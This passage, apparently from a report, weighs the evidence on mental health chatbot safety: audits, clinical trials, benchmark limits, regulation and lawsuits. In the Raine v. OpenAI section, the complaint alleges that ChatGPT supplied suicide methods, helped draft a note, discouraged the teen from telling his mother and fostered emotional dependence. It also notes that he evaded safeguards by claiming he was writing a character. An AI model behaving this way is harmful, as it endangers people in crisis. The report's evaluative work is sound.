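| Flagged sessions, minus those the psychologists cleared | 536 | 0.56% |
| All sessions with real risk, estimated from a smaller sample | about 200 | 1.5% |
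| Confirmed sessions that the classifier had missed | 80 | 3.75% |

The researchers' headline figure is 0.38%, but 264 of those 800 sessions contained no suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The 1.5% figure is the closest estimate of how often Ash fails people at risk. It is rough because only six of the 600 randomly chosen sessions it comes from contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians read those 600 sessions without knowing the software's result.

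Ash gave crisis resources in all six. When a sample of $n$ contains no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (this is the 95% upper limit, known as the rule of three). *Beyond Simulations* applies the rule to all 600 sessions and gets 0.5%. But Ash had no chance to fail in the other 594, since nobody in them was at risk. For the six that matter, the exact limit is

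$$1 - 0.05^{1/6} \approx 0.39$$

The random sample alone can't rule out that Ash fails 39% of users at risk. The larger audit makes so high a rate unlikely, but it gives only a minimum number of failures, as Insel also notes, because it counted failures only in sessions the language model had flagged. The model flagged all six at-risk sessions in the random sample, but with so few, its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. The researchers calculate that there would then have been about 5.5 failures instead of three, assuming Ash did equally well in the sessions the model missed. Ash probably did worse there, since a hint too subtle for one language model may well be too subtle for another.

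Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot. The transcripts are private for good reason, so outsiders can't check them. Users who agree to share their data may also differ from those who don't. But no general-purpose chatbot company has published an audit this detailed, and the results are encouraging for Ash. They provide little evidence about ChatGPT, where people bring up their troubles in the middle of other tasks.

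### Trials of therapy chatbots

The audit did not follow users to see how they fared. Clinical trials do, and they have a comparison group. Three recent ones used the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27:

| Chatbot | Participants | Compared with | Effect on depression | People the researchers excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 adults | Waiting list | 3.5 points better after 4 weeks | Those in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis |
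| Kai | 995 students in Israel | Waiting list and group therapy | 2.0 points better than the waiting list after 12 weeks | Those with a severe psychiatric disorder or already in therapy |
| Wysa | 76 NHS patients, of whom 46 finished | Usual care | No clear difference after 12 weeks | Those with suicidal ideation, severe symptoms or a major mental illness |

Therabot is a generative chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College trained on therapy dialogues written by experts. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that depression scores fell by 6.13 points among its users and by 2.63 points among people on a waiting list. Anxiety and disordered eating also improved more among Therabot users. The participants rated their own symptoms and knew whether they had the chatbot, which tends to make a treatment look more effective than it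 is.

Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* reports that staff had to step in 15 times over concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. About 100 people used Therabot and sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff made about one correction for every 2,000 messages, or one for every eight users. This happened even though the trial's registry entry (Veeva's *Chatbot for depression, anxiety and eating disorders*) lists active suicidality under treatment as a reason for exclusion. The trial's good results came from a chatbot that staff supervised, so a company that released it without supervision couldn't assume it would be as safe.

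Kai's result looks more impressive because Kai beat both group therapy and a waiting list. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, report that Kai's users ended up about 2.2 points less anxious than students in group therapy, on a scale from 0 to 21. A second paper, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (2026), seems to describe the same trial with 977 of the students, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation. It does show that the difference arose because anxiety fell by 0.9 points among Kai's users and rose by 1.2 in both other groups.

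More than half of Kai's advantage on anxiety therefore came from people who weren't using it getting worse. Because participants were assigned at random, Kai probably did protect its users from whatever was making the others anxious (the trial took place in Israel in 2025, during wartime). But the group therapy did no better than a waiting list on anxiety, so outperforming it doesn't show that Kai can match a therapy that works. Licensed clinicians also reviewed the conversations that Kai's software flagged as risky.

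The Wysa trial is the closest to ordinary care and the least conclusive. Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, planned to recruit 480 patients in London who had been referred for talking therapy, but recruited only 76. Depression scores improved by 2.6 points both with and without Wysa. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between groups runs from 2.8 points better with Wysa to 3.4 points worse, so Wysa could have helped or harmed by a clinically meaningful amount. Patients in both groups also had about six therapy sessions during the trial, which would make any effect of the app harder to detect. The version tested, from 2022 and 2023, relied on a library of prepared content.

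*Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, a review of reviews, cites a moderate to large average effect on depression across earlier trials (0.61 standard deviations), with small or no reliable effects on anxiety. So there is fair evidence that some therapy chatbots relieve depression in people with mild or moderate symptoms. But all three recent trials excluded many of the people for whom a missed suicidal disclosure would be most dangerous.

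The trials are also far too small to detect rare harm. Even if none of Kai's 336 users had come to serious harm, the true rate could still be almost 1 in 100, by the rule of three. If a chatbot doubled the share of users who attempted suicide from 0.1% to 0.2%, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

Common problems are easier to study, provided there is a comparison group. In a trial of an app that uses generative AI to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, 37% of users and 38% of the control group reported a health problem or stressful event during the study (*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*). Without the control group, readers could have mistaken the 37% for harm caused by the app. Counts of safety alerts also need careful interpretation. In a pilot study of another chatbot,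 8% of participants set off an alert, but staff reviewed every case within two hours and found that none needed a call (*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*).

### What a test score measures

Since trials are slow and small, most claims about safety come from tests with invented users. A test can show that a chatbot is capable of a dangerous reply, and it can compare two chatbots on identical messages. Turning its score into a rate of failure in real use is much harder, because that rate depends on how often each kind of situation comes up:

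$$F = \sum_k w_k f_k$$

where $w_k$ is the share of at-risk conversations that are of type $k$ and $f_k$ is the chatbot's failure rate on that type. Suppose a chatbot fails on 2% of plain disclosures and 40% of scattered hints. A test with equal numbers of each gives a failure rate of 21%. If only 5% of real disclosures were scattered hints, the true rate would be 3.9%, and if 70% were, it would be 28.6%. Nobody knows the real proportions. A test made up entirely of single, explicit messages gives the hints no weight at all, even though models do worse on them.

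Scores also vary with what the testers call harmful. *Beyond Simulations* includes results for several general-purpose models on existing tests. GPT-5.1 responded appropriately nearly 100% of the time to one set of plainly unsafe requests about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. But 44% of its replies about suicide and self-harm counted as potentially harmful when the prompts came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

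Caution can be mistaken for safety too. When tested on the 30 questions about suicide that McBain's team at RAND had used, Ash never gave a direct answer to the high-risk ones. But it also directly answered only about 5% of the very low-risk questions, while the GPT-5 models answered all of those. The researchers acknowledge that Ash's reluctance to answer could reflect good judgement or indiscriminate avoidance.

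### Who decides what a good reply is

Human experts set the standard for most tests, and they often disagree. Peart and colleagues describe a study by Jafari and colleagues in which three psychiatrists showed poor agreement when rating 360 single replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok 4 and Llama 3.2. Peart and colleagues attribute this to differences in whether the psychiatrists prioritized safety, engagement or cultural context. A psychiatrist who prioritizes safety may want a crisis number in the opening line, while one who cares more about engagement may think the number will end the conversation. The average of their ratings may not reflect any psychiatrist's idea of good care.

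OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. They would have agreed 50% of the time if each had called a random half of the replies desirable. A chatbot that gains three points on a test scored by such ratings may only have come closer to one group's preferences.

VERA-MH is a public test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, created by the US mental health company Spring Health. It rates how well a chatbot detects risk, asks about it, guides the user to human care, supports the user, and respects the limits of what an AI should do. To check the test, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had language models play users with ten profiles in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro (*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*). Three clinicians and an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's replies, rated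 each conversation.

The clinicians agreed well with one another (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and agreement between the judge and their consensus was slightly higher (0.81). This is good evidence that a language model can apply these instructions much as a trained clinician would. But all six clinicians worked for Spring Health, had practised with the instructions and had received feedback between batches, so psychiatrists from different hospitals would probably have agreed less.

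Agreement on the rules also doesn't show that the rules are right. In VERA-MH, a chatbot that misses a sign of risk gets the worst rating, "high potential for harm", while one that flags risk where there is none gets "suboptimal but low potential for harm". A false alarm would therefore count as a minor fault even if it drove someone away from the only place they felt able to talk. Nobody has yet shown that users of high-scoring chatbots fare better.

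The simulated users are another weak point, since the clinicians gave them mixed ratings for realism. They were also instructed to be more or less open about their suicidal thoughts, but the difference wasn't always noticeable. Real people contradict themselves and change the subject, sometimes after two days away. If a simulated user expresses itself more clearly than a real person would, the chatbot will look better than it is.

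An LLM judge without detailed instructions may be too lenient. In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) gave three models a standard training exercise for mental health staff. The models rated two possible clinician replies to each of 24 remarks from a suicidal patient, on a scale from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate).

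| Model | Average rating above the experts' | Correlation with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.96 |

The models ranked the replies in nearly the same order as the experts but scored them higher. Models like these could still be used to compare two chatbots, but they would pass some replies that an expert would fail, so their pass rates would be too high. The models date from mid-2024, and VERA-MH's results suggest that newer ones with stricter instructions do better. Claude's overall accuracy was higher than that of most groups of professionals in earlier studies, including psychiatrists, so replacing the model with an untrained human grader would not necessarily help.

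### Deaths after chatbot use

News reports have described deaths and psychiatric emergencies among people who had been confiding in a chatbot, and some families have sued. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of such reports, found at least three suicides or attempts in which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had contributed.

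With this many users, some would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect. If the 900 million people who use ChatGPT each week had a suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, 90,000 of them would die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT prevented a tenth of those deaths, 81,000 people would still die after using it, and if it added a tenth, 99,000 would. We can't tell these possibilities apart from a handful of news stories. The stories are also a biased sample, because journalists are more likely to report a death with a disturbing transcript than a user who calmed down and went to bed.

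As with psychosis, the order of events is often unclear, since people may use a chatbot more because they are getting worse. Insel similarly points out that roughly half of the people who die by suicide are in treatment for a mental disorder, yet nobody concludes that the treatment killed them.

A transcript can prove that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, which is a failure whether or not harm followed. It may also show the user acting on that advice soon afterwards, which makes it more plausible that the advice contributed to what happened in that case, as it would if a human had given it. But the transcript does not show how many other users are affected or, if the user died, whether they would have lived without the advice.

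### The comparison each claim needs

Arguments about whether chatbots do more good than harm often go wrong because critics compare the chatbot with a good therapist, while supporters compare it with a year on a waiting list.

| Claim | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|
| A chatbot is better than no care | Similar people who get neither a chatbot nor treatment |
| A chatbot helps people who are waiting for therapy | Others on the same list who don't get the chatbot |
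| A chatbot can replace a therapist | A therapist giving an effective treatment to similar patients |
| A therapy chatbot is better than a general-purpose one | People who use ChatGPT or a similar assistant for the same problem |
| A safeguard prevents harm | The same chatbot without the safeguard |

Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list can make it look better than it would against people left to manage on their own, because people who expect treatment in eight weeks may put off looking for help elsewhere. People on the waiting list can also use ChatGPT, so a trial may be comparing two chatbots. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, addressed this by randomly assigning 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT, or to questionnaires alone. More trials should include a ChatGPT group, because many patients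 would otherwise use ChatGPT.

Only the largest companies have enough users to measure rare harms. OpenAI, for example, could give a new safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its users a few weeks before the rest. A month later, it could ask people in both groups who had agreed to take part whether they had sought help, harmed themselves or stopped confiding in anyone. The company would learn more about the safeguard from their answers than from another thousand simulated conversations.

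## Regulation, professional duties and lawsuits

No US health regulator requires makers of general-purpose chatbots to run such an experiment or report the harms they already know about. Duties of this kind apply to medical devices and licensed clinicians, and most chatbots are neither.

### How an error becomes an injury

Suppose a company sells a "wellness companion" for people who feel low. It doesn't claim to treat depression, so no regulator reviews it. The company tests it carefully with one language model, but in March the supplier replaces that model with a newer one that misses more hints of suicidal thoughts, and nobody repeats the tests. In April, a woman hints at suicide over several evenings. The safety classifier eventually flags her messages, but the alert goes to a shared inbox that nobody has to read at weekends. She attempts suicide and survives. Her sister complains to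 the company, which has no duty to report the complaint to anyone, and other users keep talking to the same model.

Missing the hints was an ordinary technical error. It led to an injury because nobody reviewed the product, retested it after the change or read the alert. The same error could easily injure someone else because nobody had to report it. A clinic that uses an AI scribe can also end up with nobody checking the notes, if the therapist assumes that the company has checked them and the company leaves all checking to the therapist.

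The main US and UK rules close some of these gaps for some products:

| Rule | Who is covered | Main requirement | Gradual or indirect distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | Makers of products intended to diagnose or treat a condition | Evidence of safety and effectiveness for all but the lowest-risk devices; reports of adverse events | No specific rule, but a reviewer could ask for tests |
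| Illinois therapy law | Anyone offering therapy in the state | A licensed professional must provide the therapy | Not addressed |
| California companion law | Operators of companion chatbots | A protocol for suicidal ideation and self-harm, with referral to crisis services | Outside |
| New York companion law | Operators of companion chatbots | Reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation and self-harm, with referral | Outside |
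| UK device law | Makers of products with a medical purpose | Evidence of safety and performance; reports of serious incidents | No specific rule |
| UK Online Safety Act | Mainly services where users share content, and search services | Action against content that promotes suicide or serious self-harm | Outside |

### What counts as a medical device in the United States

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers that intention from the company's claims, the product's design and how the company distributes it. A presentation by FDA (2025) gives three examples. An app that sends daily motivational tips is not a device. An app that teaches people with diagnosed anxiety a "Skill of the Day" is a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules because the risk is low. The FDA actively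 oversees apps that provide computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders.

A chatbot can hold a conversation much like therapy while its maker describes it as offering motivational tips. The FDA acknowledges in its *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) that most commercial mental health apps are consumer wellness products it has not reviewed. By November 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, none of them for mental health. In *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a page published by an app company, Moen (2026) counts 1,614 authorised AI devices in September 2026 and still finds no generative AI product for a mental health condition.

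The FDA updated its wellness policy in January 2026, but the new version does not specifically address AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the agency also relaxed enforcement that month for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician.

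Device status matters both before and after a product goes on sale. Device manufacturers must report certain adverse events and product problems to the FDA, while clinicians and patients may do so voluntarily. A manufacturer can also agree a "predetermined change control plan" with the agency, which sets out how the software may change without a new application. For a generative model, the agency would look at the limits on automatic updates and at how the company tracks performance afterwards. Because the wellness companion is not regulated as a device, the company selling it has none of these obligations to the FDA.

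### The November 2025 meeting and what followed

On 6 November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health. The chair said the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools (FDA, *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary*, 2025), which are the products most people use. Instead, the committee considered a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with major depression who has refused therapy.

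FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) lists the committee's advice on AI therapy apps. A clinician should examine the patient first, partly to look for physical causes, and the two should agree on a plan in case symptoms get worse. The app could have a one-tap button for emergency help, and the app's label should make clear that it isn't a human therapist. Trials should account for false negatives, such as missed warning signs, and waiting lists may not be ideal comparison groups.

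The committee was more comfortable with AI treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that the committee hesitated to recommend that children and people at risk of suicide use it without a clinician's oversight. Companies don't have to follow the committee's advice.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices. According to the agency's page about it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is not guidance and changes no policy. The proposed framework rates risk by how independently the software acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Under it, a chatbot that treats suicidal patients without human involvement would rank as far riskier than one that suggests breathing exercises.

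The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA's paper does not settle which products count as devices. The company selling a device would have to evaluate the finished product even if another firm supplies the model, and the FDA asks how that company could detect and respond to the supplier's updates. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval if devices were monitored more closely afterwards.

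The FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main US business lobby, argues in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay access to useful tools. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that in November 2026 the FDA was still only planning to develop a policy. Covington warns that a formal policy may take months or years.

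The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* lets selected companies offer unauthorised devices as part of clinician-supervised care under a new payment scheme of Medicare, the public insurer for older and disabled Americans. Eligible conditions include depression and anxiety. The agency expects to choose up to about ten companies in each of four clinical areas and excludes devices that could pose a serious risk. It may decline to enforce several requirements, possibly including those on informed consent and ethics review. In return, it expects companies to collect data and eventually apply for authorisation.

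The London company Limbic is taking part in the FDA pilot with an AI voice agent that will deliver 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy by phone, with a clinician overseeing the service (Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*). MedTech Dive reports that the Denver company SonderMind has also joined. The pilot could produce the real-world evidence that wellness chatbots rarely supply. But the FDA gives reporting every six months as an example schedule, which would be slow if an update made the calls less safe in the first week.

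### State laws on AI therapy and companion chatbots

Illinois has one of the strictest laws on AI in therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, reserves therapy for licensed professionals. They may use AI for administrative work and support tasks such as drafting notes, but they remain responsible for the output, and patients must consent in writing before AI records or transcribes a session. AI may not make therapeutic decisions independently or conduct therapy with a client. Fines run up to $10,000 per violation.

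The Illinois Act exempts peer support, religious counselling and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so the wording of a product's marketing may decide whether the ban applies, as it does under device law. A general-purpose chatbot that isn't presented as a therapist can probably still answer questions that a therapy chatbot is barred from answering.

California and New York regulate companion chatbots without banning them. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both laws define a companion chatbot largely by what it can do, such as sustaining a personal relationship over many conversations, so they may cover some general-purpose chatbots. Both require the chatbot to remind certain users that it isn't human.

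The duty to refer a user to crisis services applies when the user expresses suicidal ideation or self-harm. Peart and colleagues conclude that both laws leave out distress that emerges indirectly and gradually. The duty would probably not apply under either law to the student who mentions sleep, food and her football team before asking about a gym membership, or to a man whose chatbot encourages him to stop taking his medication. When a law does apply, a company may be able to comply by showing little more than a crisis banner.

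From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The public will know more than it does now, but the number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. It will be high if a company sends a hotline number to everyone who complains about a bad day, and low if the company's classifier misses most hints of suicidal thoughts. Regulators would learn more if companies also had to report the deaths and serious injuries they knew of, and the results of checks on a random sample of conversations.

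### The gap in UK law

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) treats some digital mental health products as medical devices, including those intended to diagnose or treat a condition. Manufacturers must report serious incidents to the agency, and patients and clinicians can report problems through its Yellow Card scheme. A chatbot for general wellbeing can fall outside these rules, much as in the United States.

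The Online Safety Act was written mainly for social media and search engines, but it now applies to some generative AI services, for instance when users share AI-made content. Peart and colleagues report that general-purpose assistants have so far fallen outside its narrow definitions. If Parliament closes that gap, companies would have to reduce content that promotes suicide or encourages serious self-harm. This could help with the worst replies, but the Act would still not cover replies that miss a hint of suicidal intent, because a reply such as a friendly comparison of gym prices contains nothing harmful to remove.

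### What clinicians have to do

Clinicians keep the same duties when they use AI. In its 2025 ethical guidance, the American Psychological Association asks psychologists to tell patients about the AI tools they use, obtain consent, protect patients' data and check the output before relying on it. In its 2025 guidance on AI scribes, NHS England also expects clinicians to review what the software writes. It adds that scribes that summarise consultations are likely to count as medical devices in the UK, so health services shouldn't let staff use any app they choose.

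Clinicians can check notes properly only if their employers give them time, and somebody also needs time to read alerts. A service that switches on suicide alerts should name the person who reads them, including at night, and tell patients when nobody will be reading them. Otherwise a patient may reasonably believe that someone has seen their message.

There is less professional guidance on patients who use chatbots on their own. The American Psychological Association advises clinicians to ask patients about chatbot use, and advises the public not to treat chatbots as a substitute for a qualified professional. During an assessment, clinicians can easily ask whether a patient has talked to an AI about their problems and what it said. It is less clear what a therapist must do with the answer. If a patient sends 300 pages of chatbot conversation the night before an appointment and page 212 contains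 a suicide plan, a court might later have to decide whether the therapist should have read that page. Clinicians can reduce this uncertainty by agreeing with patients in advance on what they will read and when.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. On 26 August 2025, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed a lawsuit in San Francisco County Superior Court against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors.

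According to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it by November. He never told his parents he was suicidal. They allege that from January 2025 ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, and later helped him draft a suicide note. They acknowledge that it repeatedly advised him to seek help, but allege that it also discouraged him from telling his mother and presented itself as understanding him better than his family did.

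The Raines also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software scored Adam's messages for signs of self-harm and flagged 377 of them, 23 with more than 90% confidence, and that the company took no action. They say that OpenAI had removed a safeguard that ended conversations about suicide, told the model to assume good intentions, and shortened safety testing to release GPT-4o sooner. They argue that the model's human-like language and displays of empathy kept users talking and made them emotionally dependent.

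OpenAI called the death devastating but denied responsibility. In its reply of November 2025, it argued that:

- Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT
- ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times
- he got around its safeguards by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as writing a character
- he obtained information about suicide from other sources, including another AI service
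- he told ChatGPT that he had reached out to people around him and that they had ignored him
- he broke the terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm

If the parents are right about the flags and OpenAI is right about the referrals, the software would have detected the danger many times but responded only with more text in the same chat, and no parent or crisis worker would have learned of it. Poor detection would then not have been the main problem. However a court rules on the argument about the terms of use, it is weaker as a matter of safety, because a person in a suicidal crisis is the user most likely to break such a rule and the one the safeguards are meant to protect.

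OpenAI announced changes on the day the lawsuit was filed, including plans for parental controls, and has since introduced alerts to parents and to contacts chosen by users. The case is ongoing, and no court has ruled on whether the allegations are true.

### Settlements and later lawsuits

An earlier group of cases ended without a verdict. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming attached to a character on Character.AI, a companion service. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October, alleging that Character.AI had marketed an untested product without adequate safeguards. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed the case to proceed. Peart and colleagues report that the two companies settled in January 2026 with several families who had sued over the suicides of teenagers. A settlement may compensate a family and persuade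 a company to change its product, but it doesn't establish fault or give other courts a ruling to follow.

Many of the suits against OpenAI are now part of *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco that lets one court manage similar claims. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits that it expected to join the proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, and in the other two, adults allege that ChatGPT caused their psychosis. Another family sued that month over a woman who died of a seizure, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her to reduce her medication. A crisis protocol triggered by talk of suicide would not have covered that conversation.

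State governments have also started to sue. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, each in its own state's courts. Florida had filed one in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also allege that the products failed to discourage suicide, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions, and that the company collected children's data without proper consent.

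### The legal theories

The families and the states rely on several legal theories:

| Theory | What the plaintiff must show | How it applies to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The design made the product unreasonably dangerous | Excessive agreement and human-like warmth kept a vulnerable user talking |
| Failure to warn | The company knew, or should have known, of a danger and gave no adequate warning | Parents did not learn that safeguards could weaken in long conversations |
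| Negligence | The company owed the user reasonable care, failed to provide it and so caused harm | Software flagged a user repeatedly and nobody acted |
| Deception | The company misled consumers | It advertised the product as safe and trustworthy |

Deception may be the easiest of these to prove, because a state generally doesn't have to show that a chatbot caused a particular death. Families suing over a death do have to show that, which is difficult. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as an independent act for which others aren't legally responsible, though with exceptions.

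American judges sometimes explain negligence with a formula. A company is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden $B$ is smaller than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

$$B < P \cdot L$$

Here $P$ is the reduction in the probability of harm and $L$ is the size of the loss. Suppose a trained person's review of a flagged account costs $20, and a court values a life at $10 million. Review would then be worth its cost if it prevented more than one death per 500,000 reviews. On these invented figures, a company would struggle to justify having no reviewers. But $B$ should also include the harm reviewers do when they act on false alarms, and nobody has measured that harm.

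Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's words are a product, which a company must make reasonably safe, or speech, which the US Constitution protects. The judge in the Garcia case declined, at that early stage, to rule that Character.AI's output was protected speech. Peart and colleagues report that, by October 2025, no court had decided whether Section 230, a 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, also covers text that a company's own model generates. Plaintiffs have a good argument that it does not, since no other user wrote the chatbot's reply.

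The courts also have to decide whether a company that detects a suicidal user must act. A therapist has such a duty because of the relationship with the patient. If judges hold that flagging a user creates a duty to act, companies will have a reason to staff their review teams properly, but they could also reduce their legal risk by flagging fewer users. A duty to look for danger as well as to act on it would remove the incentive to flag fewer users, but it would mean more monitoring of private conversations. No court is known to have held a chatbot company liable for a user's suicide after a full trial, so companies are designing their safeguards without knowing what they will be legally required to do.

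### Strict limits and access to care

Supporters of laws like Illinois's argue that states license therapists because patients can't judge the quality of therapy while they are unwell. States can revoke the licence of a therapist who gives dangerous advice, but chatbots have no licence, and their makers can change them overnight. The evidence of benefit also comes mostly from people with milder problems, so it doesn't support selling AI therapy to everyone.

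Opponents of bans on AI therapy point to what happens to people who get no care, because a ban doesn't provide them with a therapist. Peart and colleagues cite estimates that 157 million Americans live in areas short of mental health professionals and that 1.7 million people in England were on mental health waiting lists in 2025. In a survey of more than 14,000 people about community mental health services in England, 42% said their mental health had deteriorated while they waited.

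A ban may also push people toward less suitable products. After the law passed, Slingshot AI stopped offering Ash in Illinois, but ChatGPT remained available. Ash later did well in an audit by its maker, so the law may have left some former users less safe if they switched to ChatGPT. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happened.

Strict limits are most justified when mistakes are most dangerous and companies make the biggest claims, as with a chatbot sold to treat severe depression without a clinician. They are much harder to justify for supervised treatment of mild anxiety in a county with no therapist. Licensing products according to their risk, with retesting after each model change and mandatory incident reports, would handle both cases better than a ban that depends on whether a company uses the word "therapy". The licensing requirement would also have to cover general-purpose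 chatbots, at least when they hold long conversations about a user's mental health, or companies could avoid it by changing their advertising.
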